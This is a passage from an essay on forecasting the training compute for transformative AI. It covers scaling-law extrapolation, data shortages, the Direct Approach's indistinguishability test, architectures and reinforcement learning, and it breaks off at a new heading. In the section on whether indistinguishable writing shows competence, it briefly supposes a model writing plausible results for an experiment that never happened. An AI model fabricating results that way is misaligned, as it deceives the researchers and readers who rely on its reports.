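A modest bend in the trend would greatly increase the compute needed. No experiment so far could rule out a drop in γ from 0.178 to 0.1 beyond 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest known training run. Cutting reducible loss a hundredfold from its level at 3 × 10^21 FLOP would then take 15.7 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 11.2.

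There is some evidence that the standard formula is already slightly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets than a power law implies. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* estimates the exponent for data separately for each model size and finds values mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, although the formula requires the same exponent for every size.

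*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other. On one large collection of runs, it predicted results far from the fitted data only slightly better than the standard formula did. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a sparser, L-shaped selection of the same runs, the new formula's error was about a sixth of the standard formula's. How well a formula extrapolates therefore depends partly on which models researchers chose to train.

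### Running out of text

Data needs grow more slowly than compute, but they still become enormous at large enough scales. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with ten trillion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. At 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP, the refit's constants imply about 1.7 × 10^16 tokens. To produce that much new text, each of the world's eight billion people would have to write about two million tokens, or more than a dozen books.

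A larger model can make up for missing data only to a limited extent. If developers had 10^14 tokens and used each one once, the data term alone would keep the reducible loss at or above 0.016, however large the model. That is about three times the 0.005 in the earlier example. Reaching 0.005 would take more than 2 × 10^15 tokens, even with an infinitely large model.

Developers can train on the same text several times, but the formula doesn't cover this. It implies that a larger model always does better on a fixed amount of data, but a larger model trained repeatedly on the same text may memorise it and predict new text less well. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, reports this problem when models were made larger and the data was repeated more often. The researchers prevented it with about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages large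 parameter values. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, but towards a limit set by the available data.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a separate law for repeated data. It uses models with 14 million and 30 million parameters to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger, some of which were trained on the same text 64 times. The predictions worked well, which suggests that scaling is also regular when data is short. But the largest model had only 600 million parameters, so applying this law to transformative AI requires extending it even further than the original.

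### Lower loss and better performance

Forecasters care about loss only because they expect a model that predicts text better to be more capable. This is generally true, but Chinchilla only matched Gopher on 2 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on 4, including formal logic and college mathematics.

Loss is most closely related to a model's abilities when researchers keep the training data the same. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss then have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* similarly finds that benchmark results follow a single curve against loss, whether the models were trained on repeated text or paraphrases of it. Developers often change the training data, which can break this relationship.

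Knowing that models with equal loss have equal ability isn't enough to predict what a model with lower loss will be able to do. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the task less than 0.1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. Steady improvement on each step therefore barely changes the success rate on the whole task at first, then raises it rapidly.

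Marin, a project that trains models openly, found that its Delphi models score close to chance on benchmarks below about 10^21 FLOP, even while the probability they assign to the right answer rises smoothly (*delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the models). The team therefore predicts that probability, then converts it into a score, using results from other models to estimate the conversion. This works only for tasks that some existing models can already do.

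Many tasks also don't follow a simple trend. An earlier study by Lourie's group found that as few as 39% scaled reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this variation between tasks as a major obstacle to prediction, and proposes training a neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. The loss is also an average over many kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and found that a smooth overall trend can hide large differences between those kinds. If little of the text involves the tasks that matter for transformative AI, average loss could improve for a long time without much improvement on those tasks.

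Turning a loss into a claim about human-level performance therefore takes a further argument, which scaling experiments don't supply.

### Predictions made in advance

The best evidence that a scaling law can be extended comes from predictions researchers made before training the model. Marin's team fitted a law to training runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP and published a forecast of the final loss for a run about 300 times larger. That run used 10^23 FLOP to train a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

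OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The method has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to models of particle collisions. The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five further models with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error in predicted loss was 0.66%.

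These successes may overstate how reliable the method is, because researchers have more reason to publish forecasts that work than ones that fail. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found that very different formulas fitted each of four datasets equally well, including the Delphi runs. Marin's result shows that careful researchers can choose a formula that extends well, but one success can't show how often they will.

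An error of 0.2% in total loss also corresponds to a larger error in compute the further the law is extended. With the refit's constants, the error in compute is about 11% at 10^23 FLOP. When the reducible loss has fallen to 0.005, almost all the remaining loss is irreducible, and an error of 0.2% either way spans a factor of about 30,000 in compute. A law could therefore keep predicting total loss extremely well and still be nearly useless for estimating the compute needed to reach a loss that low.

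The published tests support extending a careful fit by two or three orders of magnitude. Starting from Delphi's largest run, an extension that long reaches at most about 10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Companies with private results from their biggest models might be able to predict loss up to about 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP, if their training methods and data stayed similar. Either range is useful for planning the next few generations of models.

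Forecasts of transformative AI usually go much further. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used the original DeepMind formula to estimate requirements across dozens of orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that its form and constants might be wrong, and that it applied only to the model and dataset in the DeepMind experiments. The formula is an untested assumption at 10^32 FLOP, which is at least two orders of magnitude beyond even the more generous limit, and at 10^35 FLOP, which is at least five beyond it.

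## Estimating the requirement from indistinguishable text

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but a forecaster still has to decide what loss would be low enough for transformative AI. In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, which bases that decision on how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell it apart from a human's. They reason that if an expert would need several scientific papers' worth, the model can probably do the thinking that goes into scientific papers. The method converts that length of text into a loss, then uses DeepMind's scaling formula to convert the loss into training compute.

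Producing text indistinguishable from human writing is a different standard from predicting text as well as a person does. Language models met the second standard long ago, because people are poor at guessing the exact next token.

### From loss to length of text

If the irreducible loss in the scaling formula equals the entropy of human text, the reducible loss, or excess loss, equals the divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Both are measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

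The divergence also determines how quickly a judge can work out who wrote a text. An ideal judge knows the exact probability that a human would write any given passage, and the probability that the model would. The judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. If a human would write the next token with a probability of 12% and the model with 10%, the token multiplies the odds of a human author by 1.2, which adds ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats, to the log odds. Other tokens lower the odds. When a human wrote the text, the average gain in log odds per token equals the divergence.

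If the judge stops at 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log odds are about 2.2. The judge will still be wrong a tenth of the time, so the average evidence for the right answer is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. Dividing this by the excess loss gives the average number of tokens the judge has to read. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory of such tests in the 1940s.

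Human experts need more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, the number of times more tokens a person needs. A slowdown of 50 could mean that people respond to each piece of evidence with a fiftieth of the confidence it deserves, or that they notice only 2% of the evidence. Both interpretations give the same average:

tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown / excess loss.

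A worse judge makes the model's task easier, so a higher slowdown lowers the compute requirement.

### A worked example

With DeepMind's published constants, the formula gives Chinchilla an excess loss of about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge would need about seven tokens to distinguish its writing from human text. If a human judge needs 50 times as much text, that comes to about 360 tokens, or 270 words.

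Now suppose the model has to last for 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI puts an average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens, so this is roughly three and a half papers. The excess loss must then be no more than

1.76 × 50 / 20,000 = 0.0044 nats per token,

which is 56 times lower than Chinchilla's. The scaling formula gives the cheapest combination of model size and data that reaches this loss, and therefore the training compute. The table shows the results with the published constants and with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues, whose team also included Barnett.

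| Quantity | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's excess loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Target excess loss (nats per token) | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Reduction needed | 56-fold | 36-fold |
| Parameters | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Training tokens | 5 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |

The refit lowers the requirement by a factor of about 400. Measured in orders of magnitude, about half of the change comes from the refit's higher irreducible loss, which leaves a smaller reduction in loss to make, and the other half comes from its steeper curve.

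The refit lowers the compute requirement almost entirely by needing less data. The published constants require about 200 times as many tokens as the refit but only twice as many parameters, because their lower data exponent means that extra text reduces the loss more slowly. Using DeepMind's unrounded exponents would halve the figure in the table to 6 × 10^34 FLOP.

*Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method from the research group Convergence Analysis, tested the refit in a version of Epoch's code. The refit lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median date for transformative AI from 2054 to 2044. The explanation also lists the constants for a fit that includes five training runs Besiroglu and colleagues left out, whose models had less than 0.4 tokens of data per parameter and unusually high losses. With those constants, the worked example needs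 only about 10^31 FLOP. Three ways of fitting almost the same data therefore give results four orders of magnitude apart.

### Two inputs from a poll

The slowdown and the length of text have a much larger effect, and nobody has measured either. Barnett and Besiroglu asked members of the Epoch team for estimates and averaged the answers. For the slowdown, the 15th percentile was about 10 and the 85th was 289. For the length, the same percentiles were about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. The worked example uses values close to the medians.

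These ranges matter so much because excess loss falls very slowly as compute grows. With the published constants, the compute requirement is proportional to (length / slowdown)^6.5, so doubling the length of text multiplies the requirement by about 90. With the refit, the exponent is 5.6 and the multiplier is about 50. The next table changes one input of the worked example at a time.

| Slowdown | Length (tokens) | Published constants (FLOP) | Refitted constants (FLOP) |
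|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | 1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 10 (15th percentile) | 20,000 | 5 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^36 |
| 289 (85th percentile) | 20,000 | 1 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 50 | 3,100 (15th percentile) | 7 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^27 |
| 50 | 142,000 (85th percentile) | 4 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^37 |

With the published constants, each input changes the result by about ten orders of magnitude. If the two inputs vary independently, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP, and the middle 90% covers about 23 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's forecast for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but on their original inputs the Direct Approach is no more precise. All of its spread comes from the poll, because the paper holds the scaling constants fixed.

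Epoch's later interactive model does allow for uncertainty about the scaling law, giving each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. That would spread the middle 70% of results over about eight orders of magnitude even if the slowdown and the length were known. The 0.05 figure is another judgement, made partly because DeepMind's experiments used internet text and not scientific papers, and it is two and a half times the standard error in the refit. The model also varies the exponents separately from the other constants, although all of them have to fit the same training runs, so it probably exaggerates this part of the uncertainty.

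The 90% confidence level is also a choice. A judge who had to be 99% sure would need more evidence, so a less accurate model could go undetected for 20,000 tokens. With the published constants, the requirement would fall to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly the same change as the refit makes.

*Now this is forecasting* shows how much these inputs can change the forecast. It used a version of Epoch's interactive model whose median date for transformative AI was 2033. Making the required text ten times longer moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one moved it to 2076. None of the values it tried seemed wildly implausible to its authors.

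Barnett suggested using an existing model to narrow the range of plausible slowdowns. On his suggestion, someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently for the length of a tweet, but not for a short blog post, should choose a value between about 10 and 50. This reasoning led him to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and to about 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. His later central estimate, for 2023 algorithms, was 10^32. The comparison with Chinchilla gives the slowdown some basis in evidence, but it tests whether text is coherent rather than whether a reader can distinguish it from human writing. These can differ, because a reader might recognise a machine's style in a perfectly coherent paragraph or miss a contradiction in an incoherent one.

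It is also unclear whether a single slowdown applies to every model. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that judges who knew they were too cautious could update faster. He thought people also wrongly take evidence for a machine as evidence for a human. The other interpretation of the slowdown, that judges miss 98% of the evidence, answers part of this objection, because updating faster on the rest can't make up for what they miss. But judges could learn what to look for, which would reduce the slowdown. It might instead rise as models improve and the remaining differences become subtler. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment on human judges to measure the slowdown and test whether it is constant.

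### Does indistinguishable writing show competence?

The method assumes that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, relies on the same idea. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate the assumption with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Few games last that long, so the program must be playing at about grandmaster level. If it regularly made worse moves, the grandmaster could use them to identify it sooner.

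The argument is strongest for an ideal judge, who would notice any weakness that showed up in the text. It is weaker for the human judge in the actual calculation, who may miss 98% of the evidence. That could include a subtle error in a proof that makes the whole paper worthless. The slowdown therefore lowers the compute requirement partly by lowering the standard of competence. Experts with plenty of time and good tools would miss less, but their slowdown would also be lower, so the estimate would rise.

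Even an ideal judge can't detect every important difference. Suppose a person flips a coin a thousand times and writes down the results. A program could invent a random list of heads and tails that nobody could distinguish from the real record, but the list would contain no information about what the coin did. Similarly, a model could write up plausible results for an experiment that never took place.

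Barnett answered that only a process that carries out the steps of good research can produce truly high-quality, non-fraudulent papers. That is reasonable, but a judge who sees only the text can't check whether those steps happened. Barnett agreed that most science requires observing the world. He described his real target as human-level reasoning sustained over long passages, and said it was questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow soon after.

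Another objection is that important papers go beyond everything written before them, so a model could imitate the existing literature perfectly without being able to add to it. Barnett replied that language models were already writing original poems in 2023, which suggests that they learn how to produce such work and don't just copy examples. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, which is stronger evidence. But developers did not get those results by training models until their prose was indistinguishable from a mathematician's, so the proofs are evidence that models can do original work but don't indicate the loss required.

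### Treating text as a steady process

The formula for the judge multiplies the average evidence per token by the number of tokens. This would be exact if tokens were independent draws, but each token depends on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as stationary and ergodic. Roughly, stationary means that the statistical patterns are the same throughout a text, and ergodic means that one sufficiently long text reveals them. Under these conditions, the average evidence per token approaches a constant as the passage gets longer.

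Language does not really meet either condition, as the paper acknowledges. A word on the last page of a novel can depend on a detail from the first. If a model's worst errors are contradictions between distant parts of a text, evidence against it will build up faster in long passages than in short ones, and the calculation will underestimate the compute needed. Events outside the text cause a similar problem, because a writer's next sentence may depend on something the model cannot know. Sempere was unsure whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries could be ergodic. He still considered the assumption a reasonable approximation, as long as forecasters state that the result depends on it.

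Sempere also worried about models that are nearly perfect but occasionally make obvious mistakes, like image generators that draw hands badly. Suppose a model matches human writing exactly, except that one token in a thousand is something no human would ever write. Its excess loss is only 0.001 nats per token, so with a slowdown of 50 the formula implies that a judge would need about 88,000 tokens. The judge would actually see the first such token after about a thousand. The formula fails because the loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but the judge reads text the model wrote. The divergences measured on these two kinds of text are usually close when a model is very accurate, but rare and obvious errors can make them very different. He did not expect this to cause much error in practice.

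The irreducible loss could be a bigger problem, because the method treats it as the entropy of human text. Barnett accepted that models might level off slightly above the true entropy, for instance because they can take in only a limited amount of earlier text at once. But if they level off even 0.005 nats above it, their excess loss can never fall to the worked example's target of 0.0044, and no amount of compute would be enough. The scaling experiments can't rule this out, because the uncertainty in the refit's irreducible loss is much larger than 0.005 nats.

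### A soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu stress that their result is a soft upper bound on the compute requirement. Being indistinguishable from an expert may be enough to show competence, but it isn't necessary. For example, a program can play the board game Go extremely well in a style no one would mistake for a human's. To pass the test in the worked example, a model has to reproduce every detectable habit of human authors across several papers, including habits that have nothing to do with good science. Developers need only one method that works, and exact imitation is probably among the most compute-intensive.

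One critic compared it to teaching students mathematics by showing them proofs with the endings cut off and making them write the rest without pausing to think or correct mistakes. Hardly anyone would learn to prove difficult theorems that way, but a student who failed could still become a good mathematician by ordinary means.

Other writers have sometimes treated this upper bound as the requirement itself. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) presents a debate between two invented characters, a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The sceptic takes 10^35 FLOP as the amount needed for an AI that can write a scientific paper, and concludes that developers have 100,000 times too little text. But an upper bound can't establish a shortage, because a more efficient method might need far less compute and text. With the refitted constants, which give a requirement of 3 × 10^32 FLOP, the shortage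 would also fall to a factor of about 5,000 if data accounts for half of the growth in compute, as the sceptic assumes.

The bound can also be too low. Sempere summed up the method as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and the conditions are demanding. The scaling formula must hold for at least six orders of magnitude beyond the largest known training run, developers must find enough suitable text, and a model that passes the test must be able to do transformative work. If any of these conditions is false, the calculated compute may not be enough, and the biological bound has the same weakness.

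Turning the bound into a central estimate takes more judgement. The original inputs put about 7% probability on requirements below 10^25 FLOP, but the largest training runs had already reached that level by 2023 without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu corrected for this with a model in which the chance of success rises smoothly with compute. They didn't just delete the part of the distribution below 10^25, because a failure at 10^25 is also some evidence against values just above it, such as 2 × 10^25. In their model, the correction fades out gradually above 10^25.

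Epoch's interactive model then shrinks the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP by multiplying each value's distance from that point, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. Epoch argued that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if developers kept using the same general kind of model, but it did not derive the 5/7 fraction from data. The same adjustment lowers the refitted result from 3 × 10^32 to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

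## What the trends assume about transformers and training methods

The scaling laws behind the Direct Approach come from one kind of neural network, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In a step called attention, each layer of a transformer compares every token in a passage with the tokens before it, gives each earlier token a weight, and mixes in information from them according to those weights. During training, the network can do this for all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips that perform many operations in parallel. The LSTM, an older kind of network, reads one token at a time and stores what it keeps from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size.

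A fitted law also depends on the data and the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in their formulas depend on how they divided text into tokens and so have no fundamental meaning. Exponents also vary between studies. Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.093 for small transformers, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154 with larger models, different data and a different tokenizer. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes almost 11 orders of magnitude more compute at the lower exponent, compared with 6.5 at the higher one.

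### How a new method changes the requirement

When developers divide compute well between model size and training data, the reducible loss is A × C^(−γ), where C is training compute. A new method can lower A, which reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss by a fixed factor. It can also raise γ, so that its advantage grows with scale, or give developers something else to scale, such as how long a model reasons before it answers. The table applies each change to the Direct Approach example, which required 3 × 10^32 FLOP with refitted constants.

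| Change | Assumption | New requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower constant | The new method needs a tenth of the compute at every scale | 3 × 10^31 |
| Higher exponent | γ rises by the same proportion as between LSTMs and transformers | About 10^30 |
| New quantity to scale | Developers add reinforcement learning or longer reasoning | The formula has no term for it |

The second row assumes that the new design is no better than a transformer at Chinchilla's scale. The design still lowers the requirement nearly 300-fold because the target is so far beyond that scale.

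Forecasters usually assume that algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale. Cotra, for example, assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years, whatever its size. A comparison at one scale can't test this assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), three modifications to the transformer helped the Chinese company DeepSeek build the best open model of its time with a tenth of the compute of its nearest rival, but the saving might be larger or smaller at 10^32 FLOP.

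### How other architectures scale

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs for comparison. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving within about 100 tokens, while the transformers' kept improving through all 1,024. This suggests that LSTMs do worse because they make poor use of information from far back in the text.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in scaling directly and found an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs. Given their exponents for the two architectures, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the LSTM's disadvantage by about 2.4. They estimate that this disadvantage was 77-fold for 2017 training runs, and it would be far larger today if the curves held.

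*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest comparison, covering over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer improved fastest with scale, although it wasn't the best design at every size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, scored slightly higher on the SuperGLUE language tests at the two smallest sizes, but at the next size it scored 70.5 to the standard transformer's 74.0. The Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, scaled badly. Roughly tripling its parameters reduced its prediction error by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer.

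These results also make it harder to apply one architecture's target loss to another. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input as it processes it, predicted text as well as a standard transformer with 738 million parameters, but it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, compared with the standard transformer's 78.3. A loss that corresponds to expert-level work in a transformer might therefore correspond to a different level of ability in its successor. The comparison is limited because the team trained every model for the same number of steps instead of finding the best mix of size and data for each.

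### Which innovations produced the gains?

For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations they examined had together reduced the compute needed 3,360-fold relative to an LSTM. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing compute between parameters and data by the Chinchilla rule contributed 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. Together they account for 88% of the total reduction, measured in orders of magnitude. The other innovations combined contributed a factor of 2.6.

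*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the earlier study behind the 22,000-fold figure, estimated that the transformer gave only a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total progress measured in orders of magnitude. The two results differ so much partly because a single multiplier can't represent a gain that grows with compute.

Most later improvements to the transformer barely changed its exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the main changes made since 2017, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Changes to optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training, also made little difference. On this evidence, there was only one large change in exponent between 2012 and 2023, which is very little data for estimating how often such changes occur.

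The estimate depends heavily, though, on the measured gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If that gap is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the results at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The team also treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP from one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP from another. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

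For small models, data may matter more than architecture or training methods. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The experimenters warn that larger models may benefit less from careful filtering. They also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, since earlier recipes became unstable or ran out of memory. If so, "2020 algorithms" might fail at 10^35 FLOP.

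### Reasoning models as a test case

Until 2024, developers improved language models mostly by scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1, released that year, relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so users can get better answers by using more computation at run time.

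Astral Codex Ten calls this change a kink in the trend, and counts only one other in the history of AI, when training runs began to grow faster around 2010. It describes the change as interesting but far short of the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected, and probably too small to show up in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. Critics reply that it changed the scaling dynamics, which were the one thing Cotra relied on. They estimate that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. They credit run-time reasoning with much of the improvement.

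Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute, although they cost more to run. That is a small gain compared with the 22 orders of magnitude that Cotra's distribution covers, and effective compute has recently grown by the same factor in about a year. But the estimate covers only a single step in 2024 and 2025, and the critics' point is about what happens as developers keep scaling.

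### How well does reinforcement learning scale?

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the share of problems a model solves, R, as an S-curve in the compute spent on this stage:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

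That extends the trend by a factor of two, much less than the published tests for pretraining do. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over two orders of magnitude, but for programs that learned to play two video games, not for language models.

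The ceiling makes it hard to derive a compute requirement from these curves. In one of Khatri's comparisons, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. That made it possible to solve 55% of the problems with finite compute, when previously no amount would have been enough. More pretraining can also help. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, points out that a larger model in the same study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

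OpenAI's charts suggest that the gains require large increases in compute. Increasing reinforcement learning compute about 10,000-fold raised its models' scores on competition mathematics from roughly 26% to 88%. At run time, a hundredfold increase in compute was enough to raise scores from about 20% to 80%.

Part of the speed-up was a one-off gain, possible because developers began with so little reinforcement learning that the first increases added little to total compute. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about a third. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI reports that in early 2025 companies including OpenAI and Anthropic expected to sustain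 their pace of scaling for only one or two more years.

Models may be able to gain more from longer reasoning at run time than the first reasoning models did. Those models seem to have stopped improving once they reasoned for longer than they had in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) argues that some models have gone well past this limit since about the end of 2025. It describes an experiment on a small model trained with at most about 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. With the standard method, the model's score on competition mathematics levelled off at about 30%. When it instead learned to reason in chunks, keeping only the end of its earlier reasoning each time, its score reached about 35% at 128,000 tokens and was still rising. The evidence that leading companies' models can also improve past their training length is circumstantial, because the companies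 don't publish how long their models reason in training.

Spending more at run time doesn't fully replace a better model. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending can also rise because models now attempt larger tasks, which would cost more for a person to do too. Only spending that rises relative to the human cost shows that developers are buying performance with run-time compute.

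### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, pretraining trends should still predict most of what the finished model can do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning well. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the same pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematics.

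However, the best way to divide compute changed with the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A scaling law for pretraining alone would leave out a growing share of the compute developers used.

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods a 14-billion-parameter model used before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In 16 attempts at each question, it used an average of 3.24 distinct methods before training and 2.66 after, so training mostly concentrated its attempts on fewer approaches. Yet 12.7% of the answers after training used a method that had not appeared in any of the original 16 attempts at the same question. The model may already have been able to use these methods, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in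 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% on one planning task, but it fell on many mathematics tests.

"Kink" is the better description for estimating how much compute is needed, because reasoning models are still transformers, they still depend on pretraining, and in the experiments so far their pretraining loss still predicts how well they perform. But the critics are right about the forecasting method. A forecast made in 2023 by extending only the pretraining law left out two quantities that developers were about to scale very quickly, and nobody has yet published a law that covers pretraining and both of those quantities at the largest scales.

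### Can a new paradigm only lower the requirement?

Developers will abandon transformers only for something that works better for the money, which suggests that an estimate based on transformers is an upper bound. A new architecture wouldn't change the compute required with 2022 algorithms, but it would lower the requirement for the year it arrived. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky similarly argues that transformative AI will arrive sooner than Cotra forecast, because either deep learning will succeed quickly or researchers will find a new paradigm before the 2050s.

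To see how such a bound could work, suppose a forecaster in 2016 had asked how much compute an LSTM would need to match what a transformer can now do with 10^26 FLOP. Gundlach's curves, extended far beyond their data, give about 10^31 FLOP. That figure would have been a correct upper bound on the compute needed, though about 100,000 times too high as an estimate.

An estimate based on LSTMs would have held only if the LSTM's curve had continued, and Kaplan's results give a reason to doubt that. A network that can't use information from thousands of tokens back may be unable to do some tasks at any size. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the compute ratio between two methods can be undefined where one has levelled off, because the weaker method would need infinite compute to match the other. In that case, the LSTM estimate would not have bounded the compute needed, and the problem might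 not have been visible in a smooth curve from small models.

Transformers could have a limit of the same kind. No published experiment has found one, which is good evidence against a limit within the next few orders of magnitude of compute, but much weaker evidence against one by 10^32 FLOP. Someone who expects a limit can defend the bound by arguing that researchers would find a replacement in time. Forethought argues that when a new design's advantage grows with compute, larger experiments make it easier to notice. Today, for example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. A timely replacement is plausible, but that is a prediction about research, which scaling laws don't measure.

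### Cotra's dependence on 2020 methods

Estimates that start from the brain also depend on current training methods. Cotra based the data requirement in her neural network anchors mainly on Kaplan's results for transformers, and she raised her lifetime anchor partly because 2020 models learned so slowly. A method that learned from less data would lower all of these estimates.

A limit on what current methods can do would affect them too. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra distinguished steady progress from breakthroughs that would turn training a transformative model from "impossible" into "broadly feasible". She therefore accepted that more compute might not be enough without a new idea, a possibility that Lin's review stresses.

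Reinforcement learning on reasoning has weakened Cotra's assumption that the whole data requirement should be multiplied by the length of the task. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, each attempt could run to 16,384 tokens, or nearly an hour at human reading speed, and the model got feedback only at the end. That is roughly a medium horizon in Cotra's terms, so each data point would be a whole attempt. By her formula, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^11 of them. The model improved at mathematics after about 1.6 million, over 100,000 times fewer, because pretraining on text had already taught it most of what it needed. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for projects lasting months, but for tasks of about an hour, Cotra's assumption greatly overstates the compute needed.

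## Estimates from the measured abilities of deployed systems

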